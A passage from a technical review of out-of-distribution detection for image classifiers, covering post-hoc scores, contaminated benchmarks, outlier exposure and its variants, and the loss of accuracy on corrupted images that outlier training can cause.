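Which score works best also depends on the network. ReAct and ASH were the two best scores on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but both became much worse on transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Relative Mahalanobis suited transformers better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc scores are tailored to convolutional networks, which would explain why the transformers were no better at detection even though their ImageNet accuracy was about five percentage points higher.

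Changing how a network is trained can improve detection more than changing the score. AugMix, which trains on blends of original and distorted images, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP, and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH. Outlier exposure gave a larger gain on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, and features from the large pretrained model DINOv2 also helped.

### Why the gains are mostly on far outliers

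Many far-OOD images differ from the training data in both subject and style, and some scores respond mainly to style. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects using DomainNet, a collection of images in which the same 345 classes appear in photographs, sketches, quick doodles and other styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on three kinds of outlier. None of the three scores in the table was tuned on outliers.

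| Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% |
| Doodles of known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% |
| Doodles of new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |

ODIN separated doodles from photographs almost perfectly, with little difference between doodles of new classes and doodles of known ones. When only the class was new, ODIN did worse than MSP and the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance. On a far-OOD benchmark, ODIN's sensitivity to doodles would have looked like a large improvement.

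### Tuning on the test outliers

Some early results looked better than they should have because researchers used examples of the test outliers to choose a detector's settings. To tune ODIN, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier set, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel shift, and kept the combination that missed the fewest outliers. They then tested ODIN on the rest of each set. With one CIFAR-10 network, the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet images missed fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN, but with another network it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

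Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of outliers used for tuning seemed unimportant. Hsu and colleagues went further and tuned without outliers, fixing the temperature at 1,000 and choosing the pixel shift from ID images alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as the outliers, this version had an AUROC of 89.6%, compared with a published 95.5% for the version tuned on outliers, and it caught 48.7% of outliers instead of 86.2%. On resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, its AUROC was 90.1%, slightly below the 91.5% of MSP.

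This comparison is imperfect because the tuned figures come from an earlier paper, which used separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100, the untuned version did better on two of the three outlier sets, so tuning can't explain all the differences. The Mahalanobis score also depended on tuning. Its original version combined several layers of the network, with weights fitted to examples of each outlier set. With SVHN as the outlier set, removing that step made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 but lowered AUROC from 97.2% to 89.9% for CIFAR-100.

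Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already proposed a remedy, which was to set up the detector with one outlier dataset, test it with a different one, and average the results over all combinations. In more than 10,000 experiments, they found the usual procedure misleadingly optimistic. The accuracy of existing methods fell towards chance on larger and more realistic images.

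### Outliers that show known classes

Errors in the test sets distort comparisons in the opposite direction. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual outlier sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of living things. Some classes overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happened to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

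A detector that correctly recognises the known object then scores lower. In one picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, a strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a missed outlier. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection.

Cleaning up the test sets improved the measured performance of detectors, especially the better ones. On Species, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of outliers missed fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, so the contaminated test sets had understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage.

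OpenOOD v1.5 still uses two of the affected sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 25.6% of Textures images, and in 20.0% after four overlapping patterns were removed. The figure for SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, was 41.6%. A detector might rank every genuine outlier in SSB-hard as more anomalous than every ID image, but be unable to tell the mislabelled images from other ID images. It would correctly order all the pairs with genuine outliers and half of the others, for an AUROC of 58.4% + 20.8%, or about 79%. Averaging this with a perfect result on the other near-OOD set gives about 90%.

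A two-point gain on ImageNet's near-OOD sets may therefore represent a larger improvement than it appears to. But contamination can't fully explain why near-OOD gains are small, since they are about as small on the CIFAR benchmarks, from which Zhang and colleagues removed many overlapping images.

The other near-OOD set for ImageNet is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built as a clean replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes ImageNet-OOD, a newer hand-checked set with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

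Even on clean data, only relative Mahalanobis and scores based on the angle between feature vectors beat MSP fairly reliably when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven methods on many ImageNet classifiers. The best combination of score and network was ordinary Mahalanobis with a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but that score often did worse on other networks. With that transformer, the maximum logit beat MSP on average but had no advantage on the hardest classes. The best combination still missed 84% of doughnuts, which it often confused with bagels, and 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions.

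Feature-based scores also failed on some very easy inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With one convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted all of these images as familiar, while MSP rejected them all. Each of the two Mahalanobis scores failed several such tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers.

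### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer scores have not changed these findings much. Tests by Krumpl and colleagues showed that other scores can still beat MSP when the task is only OOD detection. But the new methods mostly rework the same ideas, such as gaps between logits, distances between features and altered activations, and each still has its own weaknesses.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) therefore combines three signals from one network. The first is an energy score, corrected for the fact that some classes have high logits on almost every image. The second estimates the smallest change in the features that would make the top class tie with its closest rivals. The third compares the network's predictions for the original image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one. It puts the three signals on a common scale using only ID images, and gives more weight to whichever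 is most unusual for the current input.

Gursoy and Mansard describe TriScore's results on standard benchmarks only as competitive. Its gains were clearer on images altered to fool the classifier, where it had a higher average AUROC than 15 other post-hoc scores on all four ImageNet networks. Several strong scores fell close to chance on at least one network, and different scores failed on different networks. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well TriScore would handle attacks designed to fool the detector too.

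## How does outlier exposure train a network to be uncertain?

Post-hoc scores can only use what an ordinary classifier has learned, so they can't separate images that the network maps to the same features. Outlier exposure (OE) instead changes the network by also training it on a large collection of images from outside its classes, called auxiliary outliers. The network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given one of these images. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced OE in 2018, hoped it would also do this for kinds of outlier that were not in the collection.

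The objective adds one term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

L = mean over ID examples of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over auxiliary outliers of [H(U, p(x′))]

H(U, p) = −(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and λ sets the weight of the new term. H is the cross-entropy from U to the prediction. It reaches its minimum, log K, when all the predicted probabilities are equal.

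Substituting the softmax formula for each p_k gives

H(U, p) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − (z_1 + … + z_K)/K

The derivative of the first part with respect to the logit z_k is p_k, and the derivative of the second part is 1/K. The gradient on each logit of an outlier is therefore

∂H/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The loss is 2.03, compared with a minimum of log 3, or 1.10, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (0.57, −0.28, −0.28). Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the top logit falls and the other two rise. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities even out and reaches zero when each is one third.

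The gradient for an ordinary labelled example has the same form, except that 1/K becomes 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. OE therefore trains the network on outliers as if each one's label were split equally among all the classes.

To reduce both terms, the network needs features that differ between ID images and outliers. It can't simply lower its confidence on every image, because the first term still rewards high confidence on ID images. The gradient passes back through every layer, so training can create these features even when classifying ID images doesn't require them.

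### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers, mostly Wide ResNets (a type of convolutional network), with OE for ten epochs, or passes through the ID training data. For CIFAR and SVHN, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, excluding any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (a set of scene photographs), the outliers came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the usual 1,000.

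The weight λ was 0.5 for images. The researchers chose it using noise and distorted ID images, such as pictures cut into patches and shuffled, so that the test outliers stayed unseen. The table gives averages over eight or nine outlier sets for each classifier, with MSP as the score before and after OE. FPR95 here measures how often ID images are wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC with OE | FPR95 before | FPR95 with OE |
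|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

OE also raised AUROC for text classifiers, with Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers, from 82.7% to 97.7% on newsgroup messages and from 61.6% to 89.3% on film reviews.

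These gains are far larger than those from changing the score alone, and some carried over to outliers very different from those used in training. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural images as auxiliary outliers, yet its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

OE helped much less on some test sets than on average. The averages for each CIFAR classifier include large gains on artificial noise or shapes, which made up three of the eight test sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, though it rose from 87.9% to 93.3% when the two datasets were swapped. For Places365, it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% when the outliers were 69 new kinds of scene.

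Training the CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure from the start, instead of fine-tuning it afterwards, lowered FPR95 from 9.5% to 6.2% and classification error from 5.3% to 4.3%. Most of the experiments used fine-tuning because it takes less time.

The other change was to use H(U, p) as the detection score, with high values indicating familiar inputs. MSP uses only the top class's probability, whereas H also depends on how small the other probabilities are, and OE trains all of them to be equal on outliers. Using H as the score raised average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 92.2% to 95.5%. The formula above shows that H equals the energy score (at T = 1) minus the average logit, so it behaves much like ODIN's high-temperature score.

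### What makes a good set of outliers

Real images worked much better than artificial ones. An earlier method trained the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learned to produce images near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network with real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the GAN method, whose inventors had tuned it separately for each outlier set, but such tuning isn't possible when the outliers are unknown.

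Using noisy copies of the training images as outliers did not help. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

Text classifiers had a similar problem. Detection was much better when the researchers first processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training text. Without this step, a network can meet the training objective by learning a superficial cue that separates the two sources, which does little to help it detect other outliers.

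The variety of the auxiliary outliers mattered more than the number of images. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10, ten classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%. More classes would normally also mean more images, so this experiment alone doesn't separate the two effects. But the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when used as outliers, while 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the full collection.

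Even fewer outlier images can be enough on an easier task. In a common anomaly detection test, one class counts as normal and all the others as anomalous. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained ordinary two-way classifiers to separate one ImageNet class from random images of other kinds. With 64 random images, the classifiers beat the best earlier methods. Detection performance dropped quickly when the researchers blurred those images slightly. This supports their explanation that each natural image works like many examples because it contains informative detail at many scales.

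Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that even one well-chosen outlier image gave an AUROC of 79.3% on this test. They needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, which is closer to the usual OOD detection setting. Random natural images were not very informative as outliers for textures or for defects in manufactured goods.

### Calibration, reject classes and density models

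OE can also make a classifier's probabilities better calibrated when some inputs belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ID and OOD images, counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong, and measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the gap was 19.4 percentage points with temperature scaling alone and 9.3 when OE was added. Much of this improvement must come from lower confidence on the OOD images, so it does not show that the probabilities for ID images became more accurate.

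A ten-way softmax always gives its top class at least 10%, even when the image belongs to none of the classes. Rescaling the top probability p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), so that a uniform prediction counts as zero confidence, reduced the gap to 6.7 points.

An alternative to uniform predictions is a reject class, an extra output that the network learns to choose for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class performed worse than ordinary ones with OE, but later results don't support this. In tests on OpenOOD v1.5 by Wan, Jiang and colleagues (*AOE*, 2026), a method with an extra outlier class had a higher AUROC than standard OE in five of six comparisons, although the smallest lead was only 0.02 points. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on plant-disease classifiers, treats an explicit outlier class as roughly an upper bound on what is achievable when the outlier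 distribution is known in advance.

The same idea helps models that have no classes. PixelCNN++ is a density model, which estimates how probable an image is by predicting each pixel from the previous ones. It should assign low probability to unfamiliar images. But after training on CIFAR-10, it assigned a higher probability to the house number in about 84% of pairs of an SVHN house number and a CIFAR-10 test image, which corresponds to an AUROC of 15.8%.

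There is no class distribution to flatten here, so Hendrycks and colleagues compared an ID image with an auxiliary outlier and penalised the model unless the outlier was less probable by a fixed margin:

max(0, number of pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

The negative log-likelihood, nll, is higher for less probable images. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised AUROC on the SVHN house numbers to 75.8%. This corrected the reversed ranking but did not produce a good detector, since a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers also flagged 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

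### Training with energy

The gradients p_k − 1/K sum to zero over the classes. The OE loss therefore acts only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on their overall level, so Liu and colleagues proposed a loss that controls that level directly:

L_energy = mean over ID examples of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

In-distribution images should have low energy. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, so the loss penalises in-distribution images with an energy above −23 and outliers with an energy below −5. This penalty replaces the outlier exposure term and has a weight of 0.1.

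If the same outlier, with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), has an energy of −12, it is 7 below the margin of −5, so the penalty is 7² = 49. The gradient on each logit is 2 · 7 · p_k, or (12.6, 0.7, 0.7). All three gradients are positive, so training lowers every logit, and the largest falls fastest. Once the energy reaches −5, the penalty is zero, even if the probabilities are still uneven.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the same data with either the outlier exposure (OE) loss or the energy loss. On CIFAR-10, the energy loss reduced FPR95, which measures missed outliers, from 8.5% with OE to 3.3%, and raised AUROC from 98.3% to 98.9%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced FPR95 from 58.1% to 47.6% and raised AUROC from 85.2% to 88.5%.

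The CIFAR-100 improvement came largely from one of the six outlier sets, SVHN, where the share of outliers missed fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. On the other five, it fell by four to seven points. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Choosing harder outliers

Most random images soon become useless as auxiliary outliers, because an image contributes almost no gradient once the network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes. Outlier mining selects images for which these probabilities are still uneven.

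Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, used a classifier with an extra outlier class and repeated the following steps in every epoch:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary collection.
2. Run the current network on them and sort them by the probability of the outlier class, lowest first, so that the images most easily mistaken for familiar ones come at the top.
3. Skip a fraction q of the list and train on the next 100,000 images.

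ATOM also alters some of the selected images to make them harder to recognise as outliers, because its main purpose is to resist deliberate attacks. With that part of the training held constant, mining reduced the share of missed ordinary outliers from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100.

Training skips the hardest images because some of them are not really outliers. The auxiliary collection contained near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and training the network to reject those would teach it to reject familiar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the detector missed 44.4% of outliers with no images skipped, 26.9% with an eighth of the list skipped and 38.6% with three quarters skipped. The reported 32.3% came from skipping half the list, a fraction Chen and colleagues had chosen using separate validation images.

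With an auxiliary collection based on ImageNet, which had far fewer near-duplicates, skipping nothing worked best, and the share missed on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.5%. Switching collections helped about as much as mining had.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving more weight to difficult outliers. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made noise slightly harder to detect, so a training set probably needs some easy outliers too. Some later methods instead choose the training outliers by sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

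### Making outliers from features

A suitable collection of real outliers isn't always available, for example in a specialised medical field. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, therefore generated artificial outliers from the ID data alone. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, creates feature vectors rather than images. These vectors are like those in the network's last hidden layer, which has far fewer dimensions than an image.

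The method first fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then draws random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps only the least likely ones, which lie at the edge of the class, at a large Mahalanobis distance from its average. It passes these vectors through the last layer to get logits, and trains the network to separate their energies from those of real examples.

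Du and colleagues focused on object detection, in which a network locates and labels each object in a picture. They trained a network on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and tested it on unfamiliar objects from another photo collection, MS-COCO. AUROC was 83.7% with either the ordinary energy score or GAN-generated outliers, and 88.7% with virtual outliers. The network's accuracy on familiar objects did not drop. On driving scenes the gap was smaller: 86.9% with virtual outliers and 85.2% with the best score in the comparison that used no outliers.

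Unlike a real image, an artificial feature vector never passes through the earlier layers. It can tighten the boundary around the features the network already computes, but it can't expose those layers to unfamiliar objects.

Later work has mostly tried to place the artificial outliers better. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that Gaussian sampling produces outliers that are too similar to each other. Their method starts midway between two neighbouring classes and takes guided random steps towards points further from both, rejecting any that land inside a class. They report that this improved FPR95 by 27% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100 over competing methods, none of which used real outliers.

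*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that artificial outliers can overlap with normal features if the network separates its classes poorly. The paper's method instead places the outliers along directions in which the training features vary little.

### Results from 2026

Wan and colleagues tested standard OE and several of its successors under the same conditions. MixOE blends ID images with outliers, and DOE and DAL make the auxiliary outliers harder during training. OCL adds an outlier class, and AOE is Wan and colleagues' own new method. The table gives AUROC, with MSP on an ordinary classifier for comparison. ImageNet-200 is the 200-class subset of ImageNet.

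| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| OE | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| DOE | 94.8% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| DAL | 94.4% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
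| OCL | 94.8% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| AOE | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

On near-OOD inputs for the CIFAR datasets, OE gained seven to eight points over MSP, far more than any post-hoc score did. This test favoured OE because the auxiliary outliers came from the same collection as Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, though their classes differed. On ImageNet-200, OE gained only about one point on near-OOD inputs, and every method trained with outliers did worse than MSP on far-OOD inputs.

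The newer methods don't consistently beat the 2018 version either, though AOE comes closest. A uniform target treats an outlier as equally similar to every class, but a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. AOE therefore replaces the uniform target with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. At a temperature of 4, the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes a target of about (0.51, 0.25, 0.25), which lowers confidence but keeps the order of the classes.

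It isn't clear that keeping this similarity explains the improvement. Wan and colleagues also gave the outliers random labels, which carry no information about which classes an outlier resembles. If each outlier gets one class at random, the average gradient is p_k − 1/K, exactly as in standard OE. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, where AOE's gain was largest, random labels scored 83.6% to 84.1%, compared with 81.4% for OE and 86.0% for AOE. Random labels therefore produced roughly half of AOE's gain.

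## When does outlier exposure fail, and what does it cost?

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested whether outlier exposure (OE) generalizes to new kinds of outlier, using training and test outliers that share no classes. For the CIFAR datasets, they took training outliers from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 classes related to CIFAR classes, and called the remaining set TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes.

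The table compares an ordinary network with one trained with OE. Both use MSP as the score.

| Training data | Near-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Near-OOD AUROC, OE | Far-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Far-OOD AUROC, OE | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

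OE again helped much more on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet-200. On far-OOD inputs, some post-hoc scores beat OE without using outliers in training. Relative Mahalanobis reached 82.9% on CIFAR-100, and ASH reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200.

Training on outliers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on the outliers, did worse than ordinary MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100.

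### Different classes from the same source

Zhang and colleagues concluded that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, whereas the CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network could therefore reduce the OE loss partly by learning to tell the two sources apart.

That shortcut would help a CIFAR-100 classifier flag Tiny ImageNet pictures but not CIFAR-10 pictures, which make up the other near-OOD set. In the 2018 experiments, OE raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures by only 0.3 points. If the gain was as small here, the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet must have risen by almost 16 points to produce the average gain of eight.

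On ImageNet-200, the training images and the outliers both come from ImageNet, so the shortcut isn't available, and the gains were small. The missing shortcut can't fully explain the small gains, though, because in 2018 outliers from the same source as the training images often gave large average gains.

The outliers used for CIFAR in 2018 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR itself was drawn. Its creators withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. Later studies often use shrunken ImageNet photographs instead, so the difference in source between CIFAR and the outliers is more of a concern.

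Sharing classes between the training and test outliers, as the first version of OpenOOD did, is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns detection into ordinary supervised classification. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule than separate classes and takes the training and test outliers from different groups of datasets, so that a network can't score well by memorising quirks of the test data.

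### Outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K

OpenOOD v1.5 has no OE result for ImageNet-1K. With all 1,000 classes in-distribution, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers. One test set, SSB-hard, already uses 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. Zhang and colleagues also knew of no method that had succeeded on ImageNet-1K by training with outliers.

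Shen, Fang and colleagues have since run the experiment with outliers from ImageNet-21K (*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). Average AUROC over four test sets was 76.7% for MSP on the original network and 81.6% after OE. Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc score that rescales the features before measuring distances, reached 88.1% without any outliers.

Even the five-point gain is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning also raised the network's classification accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%, and a better classifier often detects outliers better. ImageNet-21K and the test sets also both include many plants and scenes, so some test outliers may not have been new to the network.

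Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, makes more use of the outliers. It learns two sets of directions in feature space, one for how ID features vary and one for how outlier features vary. It scores an image by how much better the first set reconstructs its features than the second does. RecOE raised AUROC to 91.1%.

However, RecOE's advantage depended on the outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 800 others as training outliers, RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for standard OE. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, RecOE still missed fewer outliers than OE.

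### Outliers unlike those in training

For *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, researchers from New York University and Capital One trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as the outliers. OE improved detection on most of the six outlier sets, but not on MNIST. The researchers think this is probably because handwritten digits differ too much from natural photographs. In 2018, however, training on natural images helped an SVHN classifier detect icons and emojis, so OE can help detect images very different from the training outliers, but not reliably.

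The team also tested a classifier with an added "unseen" class. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. They then showed it the other CIFAR-100 classes, and used a language model to measure how similar each class name was to the names of the training classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

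This experiment used only two outlier classes, whereas OE normally uses hundreds, so it shows how the method can fail but not how often it does. As the previous section described, an extra outlier class trained on a broad collection performs about as well as standard OE.

### Lower accuracy on altered images

OE can also make a classifier worse at its main job when familiar objects look different. The same team tested its CIFAR-10 networks on three datasets with covariate shift:

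- STL-10 contains photographs from another source, and the team used the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10.
- CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds many images from ImageNet.
- CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise.

OE reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. Part of the loss on STL-10 and CINIC-10 may have occurred because OE had trained the network to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs, which make up all of STL-10 and most of CINIC-10. This can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10.

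Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, offer a more general explanation. A network may represent a noisy picture of a truck much as it represents an unfamiliar object. Training it to be uncertain about one can then make it uncertain about the other. They prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss for altered images of known classes:

loss on altered images ≥ C − √2 · √(H − log K) − 2d

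H is the average OE loss on the test outliers, K is the number of classes, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of classifier. The distance d measures how much more two classifiers of that type can disagree on altered images than on outliers. As OE succeeds, H falls towards its minimum of log K, the middle term shrinks to zero, and the lower bound rises.

The bound doesn't prove that accuracy must fall. If d is large, it allows the loss to be very small. It also concerns cross-entropy loss, which can rise when a network becomes less confident even if every label stays correct.

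However, accuracy fell in most of their experiments. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images with Gaussian noise. ImageNet-RC is a shrunken version of ImageNet, and AUROC is averaged over several sets of outliers.

| Training data | Training outliers | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.1% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
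| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.0% | 72.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.0% | 56.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.2% | 45.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.2% | 46.3% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | None | 85.2% | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 89.1% |

On the CIFAR datasets, outlier exposure greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy images by 7 to 15 points. On ImageNet-200, it lowered that accuracy by almost nothing but raised AUROC by only two points. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed in any of these cases, so someone who checked only that figure would miss the loss on noisy images.

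The increase in errors also depends on how heavily the OE term is weighted in training. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied this weight, λ. With λ at 0.0005, the share of outliers the network missed fell from 35.2% to 8.4%, while its error rate on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 13.6%. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the 2018 image experiments, it missed 5.6% of outliers but misclassified 18.5% of noisy images. The smaller weight gave most of the improvement in outlier detection with less than half the added error on noisy images.

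### Attempts to keep the accuracy

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also proposed a training method, DUL, meant to avoid the trade-off. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the Dirichlet parameters (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) both give average probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), but the first distribution is much more spread out. DUL trains the network to produce a wider spread for outliers while keeping the average probabilities close to what they were. The detector uses the spread as its score, so the network doesn't have to give outliers uniform predictions.

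With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, DUL's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 88.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's, and its AUROC was 98.5%. On ImageNet-200, DUL slightly improved both accuracy, to 75.6%, and AUROC, to 89.3%.

When the researchers added the same constraint to standard OE, accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.4%, but the share of outliers missed rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. This supports their explanation, because standard OE works by flattening the predictions that the constraint keeps from changing.

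SCONE, an earlier method introduced in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), instead trains on unlabelled "wild" data, a mixture of ordinary images, altered images of known classes and images of new classes. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests with ImageNet-RC, SCONE preserved accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 images but had an AUROC of only 89.6%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on noisy images fell to 78.8%.

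Papers on more recent OE methods often emphasise accuracy on ordinary images. RecOE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.8% before fine-tuning and 94.7% after, and Wan and colleagues stress that AOE preserves ID accuracy. The noise experiments show that neither result rules out a large loss of accuracy under covariate shift.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changes in an image's appearance range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. Lower confidence is useful when the task is impossible, because the classifier should not give an answer. The drawback of OE is clearest when an ordinary classifier could still have labelled the image correctly.

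### When random images are the wrong outliers

In anomaly detection with a single normal class, the choice of outliers can matter a lot. A few dozen random photographs can be enough to train a good detector, but a bad choice can make it perform worse than chance. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier image for each of ten ImageNet classes. A standard two-way classifier averaged an AUROC of 75.5% with the best images and 26.3% with the worst, where chance is 50%. They used test results to guide the search, so these figures are extremes rather than typical outcomes.

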